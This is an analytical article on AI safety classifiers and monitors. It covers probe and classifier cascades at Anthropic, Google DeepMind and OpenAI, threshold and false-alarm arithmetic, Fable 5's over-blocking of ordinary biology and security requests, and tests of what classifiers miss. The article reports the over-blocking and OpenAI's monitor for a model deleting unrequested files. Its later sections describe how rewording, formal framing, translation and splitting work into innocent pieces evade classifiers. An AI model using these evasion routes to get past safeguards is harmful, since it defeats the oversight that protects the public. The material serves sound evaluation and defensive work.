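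final logit = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

Suppose the probe's logit is 2, a score of 0.88, and the larger classifier's is −4, a score of 0.02. The probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, so the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, a score of 0.33. The classifier has lowered the score from the 0.88 that the probe gave alone.

Combining the probe with a text classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, the probe's ranking of cases agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an attacker will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its final output. The evidence for this is less direct, because the attackers in the stored exchanges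 could not adapt to the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier suggested that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. The combined system held up best of the four systems under live red-teaming, but that test does not isolate the probe's contribution.

### What the four systems cost

Cunningham and colleagues compared the computing costs of their systems, with the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

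| System | What reads the traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for requests, another for answers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier, then a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8 |
| Production system | A probe, then a text classifier as well for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5 |

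The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold drop from 150 to 27.8. The updated second-stage classifier and more efficient software would by themselves have cut the figure by a factor of three, to about 50. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of 1.8.

The same figure of 50 helps explain the last row. If the probe uses almost no compute and passes 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, the system should use about 5.5 per cent of 50, or 2.75, which is not far from the reported 3.5. Almost all of the compute now depends on how much traffic the probe passes on. The 5.5 per cent comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, during which the classifiers ran in the background without affecting users. A service with more chemists among its customers might well pass on more traffic and so need more compute. Only exchanges that reach the second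 stage are delayed further, so chemists would also wait more often than other users.

These percentages compare classifiers with older classifiers. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their 2025 system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the guarded model, using Anthropic's prices per token and the average lengths in their sample. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1 per cent when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Part of that difference arises because Opus is more expensive to run than the Sonnet model in the 2025 estimate, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage.

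A developer can also reuse less of the guarded model's work than a probe does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which shared the earlier layers with the model. With an illustrative compute overhead of 4.25 per cent, it performed about as well on prompts about biological weapons as a separate classifier with an overhead of 25 per cent. A probe with an overhead of 0.1 per cent performed between separate classifiers with overheads of 2 and 9 per cent. The true overheads are confidential, but their order is unlikely to change. The retrained layer may be the better first stage for a developer who can spare a few per cent of extra compute, though none of these versions had faced attackers who were targeting them.

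### Google DeepMind's probes and very long requests

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on exchanges cut to 20,000 tokens, but some users send a model a whole codebase. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that look for cyber attacks in requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The long test prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attack prompts had a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The team trained most of its probes only on short requests, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

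The results depended heavily on how a probe turned a score for each token into one score for the whole request.

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.03% | 1.23% |
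| Average with learned weights, also trained on long requests | 1.34% | 1.17% |

With a plain average, one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the score. Taking the maximum avoids this, but with that many tokens to score, the probe is more likely to give at least one a falsely high score. The fourth design averages scores over short windows and takes the highest average, which is similar to the 16-token smoothing in Anthropic's probe. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long requests without the extra training compute, so Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

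The choice of design also mattered far more than luck in training. Training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the best result typically reduced the error only slightly, whereas changing the design reduced it more than ten times as much. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best ones, produced a probe of similar quality.

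Google DeepMind's cascade relies more on its probe than Anthropic's does. A request that scores below the lower of two thresholds goes through, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and one in between goes to a language model prompted to classify it. The language model's verdict then replaces the probe's, whereas Anthropic averages the two. This suits a probe that is usually right when it is confident, but the language model never checks the probe's confident mistakes, whether they are missed attacks or false alarms.

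The chosen probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Its weighted error was 2.64 per cent, against 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier. Sending about 8 per cent of requests on to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. A cascade of this kind could do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide and many overlap.

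This work informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. The published experiments cover only requests, including multi-turn conversations, and do not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. Each probe reads a single middle layer, and the Anthropic results suggest that reading all layers might improve it.

### OpenAI's topic filter and its pause

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade whose first stage checks a message's topic rather than its danger. A fast classifier determines whether the message is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, this topic filter uses both text classifiers and classifiers that read activations, and a message goes to the second stage if any of them flags it. The second stage is a safety reasoner,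 a language model trained to decide which category, if any, in a written list of threats an answer belongs to. It blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

Anthropic's first stage is trained to look for harmful exchanges, including jailbreak attempts. A first stage could instead look for a topic, which is probably easier to recognise than an intention, and which users may find harder to disguise while still getting a useful answer. But a topic filter has to send every ordinary question about its topic to the second stage, which uses more compute. A student revising cell biology is sent there along with anyone planning an attack, so the share of traffic that reaches the second stage cannot fall much below the share that concerns the topic. If the topic is cybersecurity, that share could be large for a service with many programmers.

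OpenAI has also found a way to make the decision to stop a streamed answer less final. In higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's activations to detect signs that it is about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer ends, and otherwise the text resumes. A false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of ending it, so the developer can make the first stage more sensitive. OpenAI first used this arrangement on two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and it trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model.

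A monitor can avoid causing delay if the model doesn't need its approval before acting. OpenAI runs one to look for misaligned conduct by the model itself, such as deleting files that the user never asked it to touch. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as the model works, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A classifier that is the only check on an answer cannot work this way, because it has to check the text before the user gets it.

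## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A lower threshold catches more harmful content and also stops more harmless content. No setting avoids both errors unless every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one. In the detective publisher's week of 1,000 answers, 20 of them with spoilers, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Spoilers caught | Spoilers missed | Harmless answers held back |
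|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 51 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches one more spoiler and holds back 39 more harmless answers. Changing the threshold only lets the publisher choose a different row, but a better classifier could improve every row.

### Choosing a threshold

In principle, the choice depends on what each error costs. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, blocking is the better choice when

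*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

A developer who considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them is still the right decision given that weighting. The rule is hard to apply directly, because a classifier's scores are not probabilities and nobody can reliably quantify how bad it is to help someone build a weapon.

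A developer can set the threshold more easily by starting from the number of false alarms that users will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers flagged 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. To do this, a developer scores every conversation, sorts the scores and puts the threshold just below the top 0.1 per cent. The method needs no harmful examples, and it makes comparisons between classifiers fair, because at equal flag rates the one that catches more attacks is better.

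The sample has to be large. In 10,000 conversations, only ten would score above the threshold, and that count is compatible with a true rate of about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. With 100 flags in 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12 per cent.

Real traffic may also differ from the sample. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated three systems on WildChat, and all three flagged less than the target of 0.1 per cent of queries in production traffic. The older pair of classifiers flagged 0.073 per cent, the exchange classifier 0.038 per cent, and the second stage of the two-stage cascade 0.036 per cent. A developer can use a public sample to choose a first setting, but has to measure the flag rate again on the service's own traffic.

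### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, that the classifier catches 95 per cent of those, and that it flags 0.05 per cent of harmless exchanges. Out of 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 and misses 5. It also flags 0.05 per cent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 5,000 false alarms. In general,

share of flags that are right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

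where *p* is now the share of traffic that is harmful, *c* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the classifier flags. Here the result is 95 out of 5,095, or just under 2 per cent.

Better recall would hardly change this. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only 2 per cent of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right at its current recall, it would have to cut its false alarms from 5,000 to 95, or about 1 in every 105,000 harmless exchanges.

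The share of flags that are right also depends on how common harmful exchanges are, which varies with who uses the service. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9,500 harmful exchanges and raise just under 5,000 false alarms, so about two flags in three would be right. A test on data with many attacks therefore makes flags look far more reliable than they are in ordinary traffic.

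Given these proportions, a company can justify withholding one answer after a single flag much more easily than closing the account. If each exchange in the first example came from a different account and the company closed every flagged account, it would close about 53 harmless accounts for each harmful one.

### Rates per query, per session and per task

A flag rate means little without its unit. If a classifier flags 0.05 per cent of queries and the flags are independent of each other, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 100 queries is

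1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

The same calculation gives very different session rates for the two figures in Anthropic's papers. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported a rate of 0.38 per cent, while Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05 per cent for their production system.

| Flag rate per query | Sessions of 10 queries with a flag | Sessions of 100 queries with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
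| 0.38% | 3.7% | 31.7% |

Real flags tend to cluster, because a conversation about viruses stays on that topic. If every affected session of 100 queries contained ten flags, a rate of 0.05 per cent per query would affect only 0.5 per cent of sessions. Assuming that flags are independent therefore gives a figure close to the upper limit for the share of sessions affected.

The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent also overstates how much the newer design reduced false alarms. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older pair of classifiers, it flagged only 0.073 per cent of production queries, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the two measurements, such as the thresholds, the constitution or the traffic. The production system flagged slightly more queries than the exchange classifier that preceded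 it, but it used less compute and resisted attacks better.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in "less than 5% of sessions" on average. If sessions averaged 100 queries and flags were independent, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about 0.05 per cent of queries, the same as the production system in the paper. If sessions averaged ten queries, it would be about 0.5 per cent. Without the average session length, nobody can tell which figure is closer. The classifiers also target different content, since those in the papers look for weapons-related content and Fable 5's initially blocked most of biology and chemistry.

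As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, the 5 per cent figure counts every fallback, including those for requests that Anthropic meant to block. Some readers took it for a false-alarm rate, including a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief, who described it as "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and reported that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in tests. The false-alarm rate across all sessions can't be higher than the figure, but the rate for a particular kind of user can be. If 3 per cent of sessions concern biology and nearly all of them trigger a fallback, biologists run into the safeguards almost every time, yet the overall rate can still be below 5 per cent.

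DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. This rate is higher than Anthropic's but does not contradict it, because a benchmark task is not a typical session. Depending on how the evaluator treated flagged tasks, a published score for Fable 5 could partly reflect the work of Opus 4.8 or include failures caused by refusals.

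### The safety margin

When Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published diagrams of its safety margin that order requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with the classifier's boundary some way into the benign side. The margin is the strip between that boundary and the requests the company worries about. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

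A margin reduces misses because a classifier's scores are imprecise. Suppose harmful requests usually score above 0.7, but an unusual one scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it, but would also flag every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. The margin also catches weak jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.75 to 0.55, the lower threshold still catches it. The same disguise might get a harmless request that scored 0.4 past the classifier, but the attacker would gain little from it. Anthropic placed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

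False-alarm figures differ in how they treat the margin. In August, Anthropic called low-risk requests that fall within the margin false positives. Its system card for Fable 5.1 instead describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and it presents the margin as intentional. Under that definition, a developer could lower its false-positive rate just by declaring more of its blocks intentional. Users would notice no difference, so the number of harmless requests blocked, intended or not, is more useful to them.

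### Refusing, falling back or holding for review

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does after a flag. A refusal gives the user no answer, while with a fallback to a weaker model the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If a fallback does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, the developer in the earlier example can lower the blocking threshold from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. That makes a wide safety margin easier to defend, provided that the weaker model cannot give much help with the harmful requests. Fable 5 therefore uses different fallback models for different fields. By September, flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

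A fallback can affect more than one answer. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memory, so a user can lose access to Fable 5 because of text that someone else wrote.

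Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation. They can then edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

Anthropic also considers false-alarm rates when deciding which blocked requests to charge for. If a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier model development blocks a request before any output, the user still pays for the input, which makes large coordinated attacks more expensive. These fields had the lowest false-alarm rates in September 2026. Requests that the cyber classifier blocks before any output are free.

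Having a person review each flagged answer before it is released could correct some false alarms, but it would take a lot of time. At five minutes each, the 5,095 flags in the base-rate example would take about 425 hours to review, and only 95 of them would concern anything harmful. Users would also have to wait for their answers and let a stranger read their conversations. OpenAI instead pauses the text while a second automated check decides whether it resumes. This avoids the wait for a human reviewer, but it is only as accurate as the second check. Human review is more practical for vetting an organisation once than for checking each of its requests.

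### Fable 5's false alarms from June to November 2026

Anthropic said in August that it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it would otherwise have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. The company's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and ordinary research can look much like weapons development. Making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Chemists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

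Complaints came quickly. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* described users whose first message had triggered a fallback. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported fallbacks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The security practitioner in SecurityBrief's article found that even routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, frequently triggered the classifier.

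Some later changes made false alarms more common for a time. Anthropic at first hid its interventions on frontier model development. When it decided to make them visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The cyber classifier it added for Fable 5's return in July also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

The first large reduction in false alarms came on 6 August, when Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier in its own apps and on its developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reached Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin,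 2026) notes that the over-blocking had become a running joke by then. One observer joked after the update that Fable 5 still refused basic questions about human reproduction.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with changes to the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the interventions as a major source of criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported another drop with Fable 5.2.

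| Change | Reported reduction | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, August update against launch | About 85% | Biology fallbacks across its products, in its own testing |
| Cyber, Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 | About 60% | Average interventions per Claude Code session |
| Cyber, Fable 5.2 against Fable 5.1 | About 60% | Blocks in early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork |
| Biology, Fable 5.2 against Fable 5.1 | About 40% | The same |

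Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that Fable 5.2 would block about 16 per cent as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4) and about 9 per cent as many biology requests (0.15 × 0.6). The figures are not directly comparable because they count different things in different products.

In August, the 85 per cent drop referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. One would expect a larger drop in this narrower group than in biology as a whole.

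The November figures also suggest that most of the remaining blocks were in cybersecurity. Blocks fell by about 55 per cent overall, by 60 per cent in cybersecurity and by 40 per cent in biology. If other fields contributed little, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. The percentages are rounded, so the true share could be quite different, but the estimate fits with Anthropic's statement that false-positive rates were lowest in the other fields.

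### A better classifier or a narrower policy

A classifier may block less because it has become better at telling harmful from harmless requests, because the developer has raised the threshold and accepted more misses, or because the policy now allows something it used to restrict. Only the first change reduces blocks without letting through more of the content that the original policy restricted.

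Anthropic attributed Fable 5.1's reduction in cyber false positives partly to its decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so the reduction does not measure the classifier's improvement alone. Suppose that 40 of every 100 earlier blocks had been for such searches. The new policy alone would remove those 40. For a total reduction of 60, the classifier would have to avoid 20 of the remaining 60 blocks, an improvement of a third rather than 60 per cent. Anthropic has not said what the real proportions were.

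The comparison is cleaner for requests that were allowed all along. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding and incident response. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. The July policy already listed this work as benign, so newly permitted uses cannot explain the drop. Either the classifier had improved or its threshold had become less strict.

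Data on misses could distinguish between those two explanations. In cybersecurity, some evidence suggests that the classifier improved. The system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a recall test of harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories, meaning that they flagged essentially all of them. In a separate test with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. A saturated test is reassuring about ordinary examples, but it can't distinguish between two classifiers that both pass, and recall on a test set doesn't measure the rate of misses in real traffic.

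The evidence on biology is thinner. The August constitution exempted benign uses in detail, which narrowed what the classifier blocked. Anthropic also reported that the classifier had become better at telling benign from dual-use queries. The narrower policy required this, because recognising biology is much easier than separating a question about a blood test from one about virology. But the announcement says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no recall or miss rate, so a reader cannot work out how much of the 85 per cent came from accepting more misses. For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec reports Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before.

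Flag rates cannot fill this gap. In the base-rate example, a fall in recall from 95 to 50 per cent would raise misses from 5 to 50, but total flags would fall only from 5,095 to 5,050, a drop of less than 1 per cent.

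## Finding what the classifier misses

To estimate how much harmful content gets through, a developer has to build a test from texts with known correct labels. Live traffic does not supply such labels, because nobody has read most of the answers the classifier passed.

### Building the test

The developer collects harmful and harmless texts not used in training, and people label each one under the written policy. The developer uses the harmless texts to set the classifier's threshold at a chosen false-alarm rate, then measures recall on the harmful texts separately for each topic, language, length and style of wording.

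Recall means little without a fixed false-alarm rate, because a classifier can catch every unsafe case by flagging everything. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model used as a classifier, caught 98.3 per cent of the unsafe cases in a benchmark of safe and unsafe behaviour by AI agents. But only 55.2 per cent of its verdicts were right, because it called far too many cases unsafe.

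Small groups of test texts give imprecise estimates of recall. If a classifier catches 180 of 200 harmful texts, its true recall probably lies between 85 and 93 per cent. If it catches 45 of 50, the range is 79 to 96 per cent. Even if it catches all of 300 harmful texts, its true miss rate could still be 1 per cent.

To find what the classifier misses, the developer can take a harmful text that it catches, change one thing at a time, and check whether the verdict changes. The developer might translate the text, reword it or place it in a longer conversation. This is less work than testing every combination. Five topics, five languages, three lengths and two styles make 150 combinations, which would require 30,000 harmful texts at 200 per combination.

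The developer also has to measure the classifier's noise, because some verdicts change for no good reason. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, reran classifiers after changing only the spaces in a request, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7 per cent of its verdicts. The instructions around the text also affect accuracy. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried seven instruction templates with Google's small ShieldGemma-2B and found that its accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent. A test should therefore use exactly the set-up that runs in the service.

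### What an average score hides

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, took about 200 texts from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and ran several models on the same texts. Four of the general language models gave these results:

| Model | Verdicts that were right | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
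| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Gemma and Qwen are close in accuracy, but Qwen missed more than three times as many harmful texts. Which of them is preferable depends on the traffic and on how bad a miss is. Hu compares models by

cost = (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate + *p* × *k* × miss rate,

where *p* is the share of texts that are harmful and *k* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 5 per cent of texts are harmful, Gemma has the lower cost only when a miss is more than about 12 times as bad. If 1 per cent are harmful, the figure rises to about 64. These comparisons hold for the models as Hu ran them, and a different threshold would change both error rates.

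Hu also tested four dedicated safety classifiers on six of the benchmarks. All four flagged fewer harmless texts than the general models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent.

An average over several benchmarks can hide equally large differences. Researchers often report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

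F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports an average F1 of 78.0 on eight benchmarks for an unnamed classifier. It scored 98.3 on a set of plainly harmful requests but 52.9 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot. The ToxicChat score is more relevant to a developer who runs a chatbot.

A classifier may tend towards one kind of error in one test and the opposite kind in another. ShieldGemma missed half the harmful texts in Hu's test, but *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 classifiers on prompts, reasoning and final answers, found that the ShieldGemma family had high recall and many false alarms.

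### Familiar and new prompts

A classifier's developers may have trained it on public benchmarks or very similar texts, so its scores on those benchmarks can overstate its accuracy. Young tested ten public classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, was right on 91.0 per cent of the published prompts but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones.

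The two sets also differ in their mix. Of the published prompts 500 were harmless, against only 10 of the new ones, so a classifier that lets nearly everything through does much better on the published set without having learned anything from it. Young's published totals make it possible to estimate recall on the harmful prompts alone:

| Classifier | Reported accuracy, published → new | Estimated recall, published → new |
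|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

The two stronger classifiers still lose 40 points or more. Llama Guard's apparent drop of 26 points mostly disappears because it caught few harmful prompts in either set.

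Young suggests that the classifiers may have been trained on the published prompts, but grants that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Many present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, and the ten classifiers together missed 87 per cent of those with a business framing. Some are questions that an honest supplier might ask, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement about whether they should be labelled harmful. The small sample also adds a margin of error of about 8 points. It is therefore uncertain whether memorisation caused the drop, but these reservations hardly explain away a fall of more than 50 points for Qwen3Guard.

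Two of the classifiers also sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, a failure that a recall figure does not show. This happened in 13.6 per cent of responses from one and 11.1 per cent from the other, and the answers sometimes included the harmful content the prompt asked for. Software that blocks only on the word "unsafe" would let such requests through, so a missing verdict should count as a flag.

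### Rewording, translation and length

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a language model to reword chatbot answers without changing their meaning, then ran six public classifiers on the results. Of the answers a classifier had confidently judged unsafe, 36 to 75 per cent, depending on the classifier, had at least one rewording that it judged safe. The reverse change, from confidently safe to unsafe, occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

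The measure is strict because a single changed verdict among several rewordings counts against the classifier. It better reflects what happens when someone can try several wordings than when a user writes only one. The same small language model wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the original meaning, so it may have missed some that changed the meaning and deserved a different verdict.

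Pinneri and Louizos then trained the classifiers to give all rewordings of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the classifiers became more consistent partly by calling more texts safe, and their accuracy fell. A target that was usually closer to the unsafe end of the scores worked better. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 44.5 to 24.7 per cent, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by about two points.

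Formal language has a similar effect. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated requests that break rules in 13 jurisdictions' AI laws and guidelines, then reworded them as professional or official enquiries. The rewording cut Qwen3Guard-8B's recall from 44 to 4 per cent, and that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which received the relevant rule with each request, from 94 to 72 per cent.

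False alarms on the matching harmless requests also fell, from 6 per cent to almost none for Qwen3Guard and from 27 per cent to almost none for gpt-oss-safeguard. The formal wording seems to have made both classifiers less likely to flag any request, harmful or not, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. The size of the drop in recall is uncertain because the rewriting also added local detail and human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6 per cent of the time.

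Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work at a security company, found much smaller effects. They tested 19 classifiers that judge an AI agent's next action. When they reworded the user's request in English, no general-purpose model changed more than 1.4 per cent of its verdicts beyond the changes expected from its own noise. But they left the action being judged unchanged, whereas Pinneri and Louizos changed the text that the classifier had to judge.

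Translating the request had a larger effect. Recall fell significantly only in classifiers with fewer than 10 billion parameters, by up to 7.4 points in Amharic. Classifiers with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block harmless actions more often, by up to 5 points. The changes were concentrated in a few requests. Translating one question about hotels into Turkish raised the share of related actions that one classifier blocked from 12 to 92 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its verdicts, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request altogether, so its stability is little evidence of how well it understands other languages.

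Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, translated the text being judged. They ran eight classifiers on short dialogues in English and ten African languages, pairing each dialogue with a policy it either followed or broke. gpt-oss-safeguard-120B had an F1 of 95.1 in English, 81.5 when only the dialogues were translated, and 52.0 when the policies were too. PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier, stayed at about 60 in all three conditions. A developer who looked only at the size of the drop would choose PolyGuard, although gpt-oss-safeguard-120B did far better when the policy was in English.

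A low miss rate in another language can also mislead if the classifier flags more harmless prompts in that language. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller classifier missed about 2 per cent of harmful prompts outside English, against 9.5 per cent in English. But it flagged about 24 per cent of harmless prompts outside English, a higher rate than in English. If the developer raised the threshold for non-English prompts until the false alarm rates matched, the miss rate outside English might no longer be lower.

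Tests of the guarded model's own refusals cannot replace these measurements, because a small classifier can be weak in a language such as Amharic even when the model behind it is not. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 recent models. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages with little training text was within one percentage point of the rate in languages with a lot. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 of 61 model configurations more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text.

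There is less evidence on long conversations. Hu and Young tested single turns, and the dialogues in *UbuntuGuard* have three to five turns. The very long attacks that Kramár and colleagues used each contained one harmful request, rather than becoming harmful gradually. A developer can measure part of the effect of a long conversation by placing the same harmful exchange early, midway and late in harmless conversations of different lengths. Conversations that become harmful gradually need their own test examples, with labels for each message and for the whole conversation.

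### Why harmful content gets through

Once a test has produced a list of misses, the developer has to find out why each occurred, because the remedies differ.

Some of the content a classifier misses lies outside the policy it was built to enforce. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and in Hu's test it missed most of the harmful texts from BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers 14 types. Many of the rules that Zhao and colleagues used concern obligations on AI developers, which general safety categories may not cover. The developer can find such cases by comparing each missed text with the written policy. Retraining on the same policy will not fix these misses, so somebody has to decide whether to widen it.

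Other misses fall within the policy but look unlike the training data. On the agent benchmark that *BraveGuard* used, Qwen3Guard caught only 15.8 per cent of the unsafe cases. A version with further training on threats to agents caught 63.9 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 48.2 to 67.4 per cent. More training examples can therefore fix many of these misses. To check whether they would fix a particular set, the developer splits the missed texts in half, adds examples similar to one half to the training data, retrains the classifier, and measures recall on the other half.

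A text's meaning may also depend on text the classifier cannot read, such as an earlier message or the question that a "yes" answers. The developer can ask people to label a missed text both with and without the earlier conversation. If their labels change, the classifier needs to read more of the conversation. But the conversation will not show whether a user actually has permission to test a server.

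Misses are hardest to find when no single message is harmful. If a classifier is meant to stop a model from revealing the murderer in a mystery novel, a reader might ask in separate conversations when the victim died, who had a key to the library and where the doctor was at nine o'clock. Each answer is an ordinary fact about the book, but together they identify the murderer. A test set with one label per message would count all three answers as correctly allowed.

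Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators had divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring for suspicious activity and then closed the accounts.

### What a filter of single messages cannot catch

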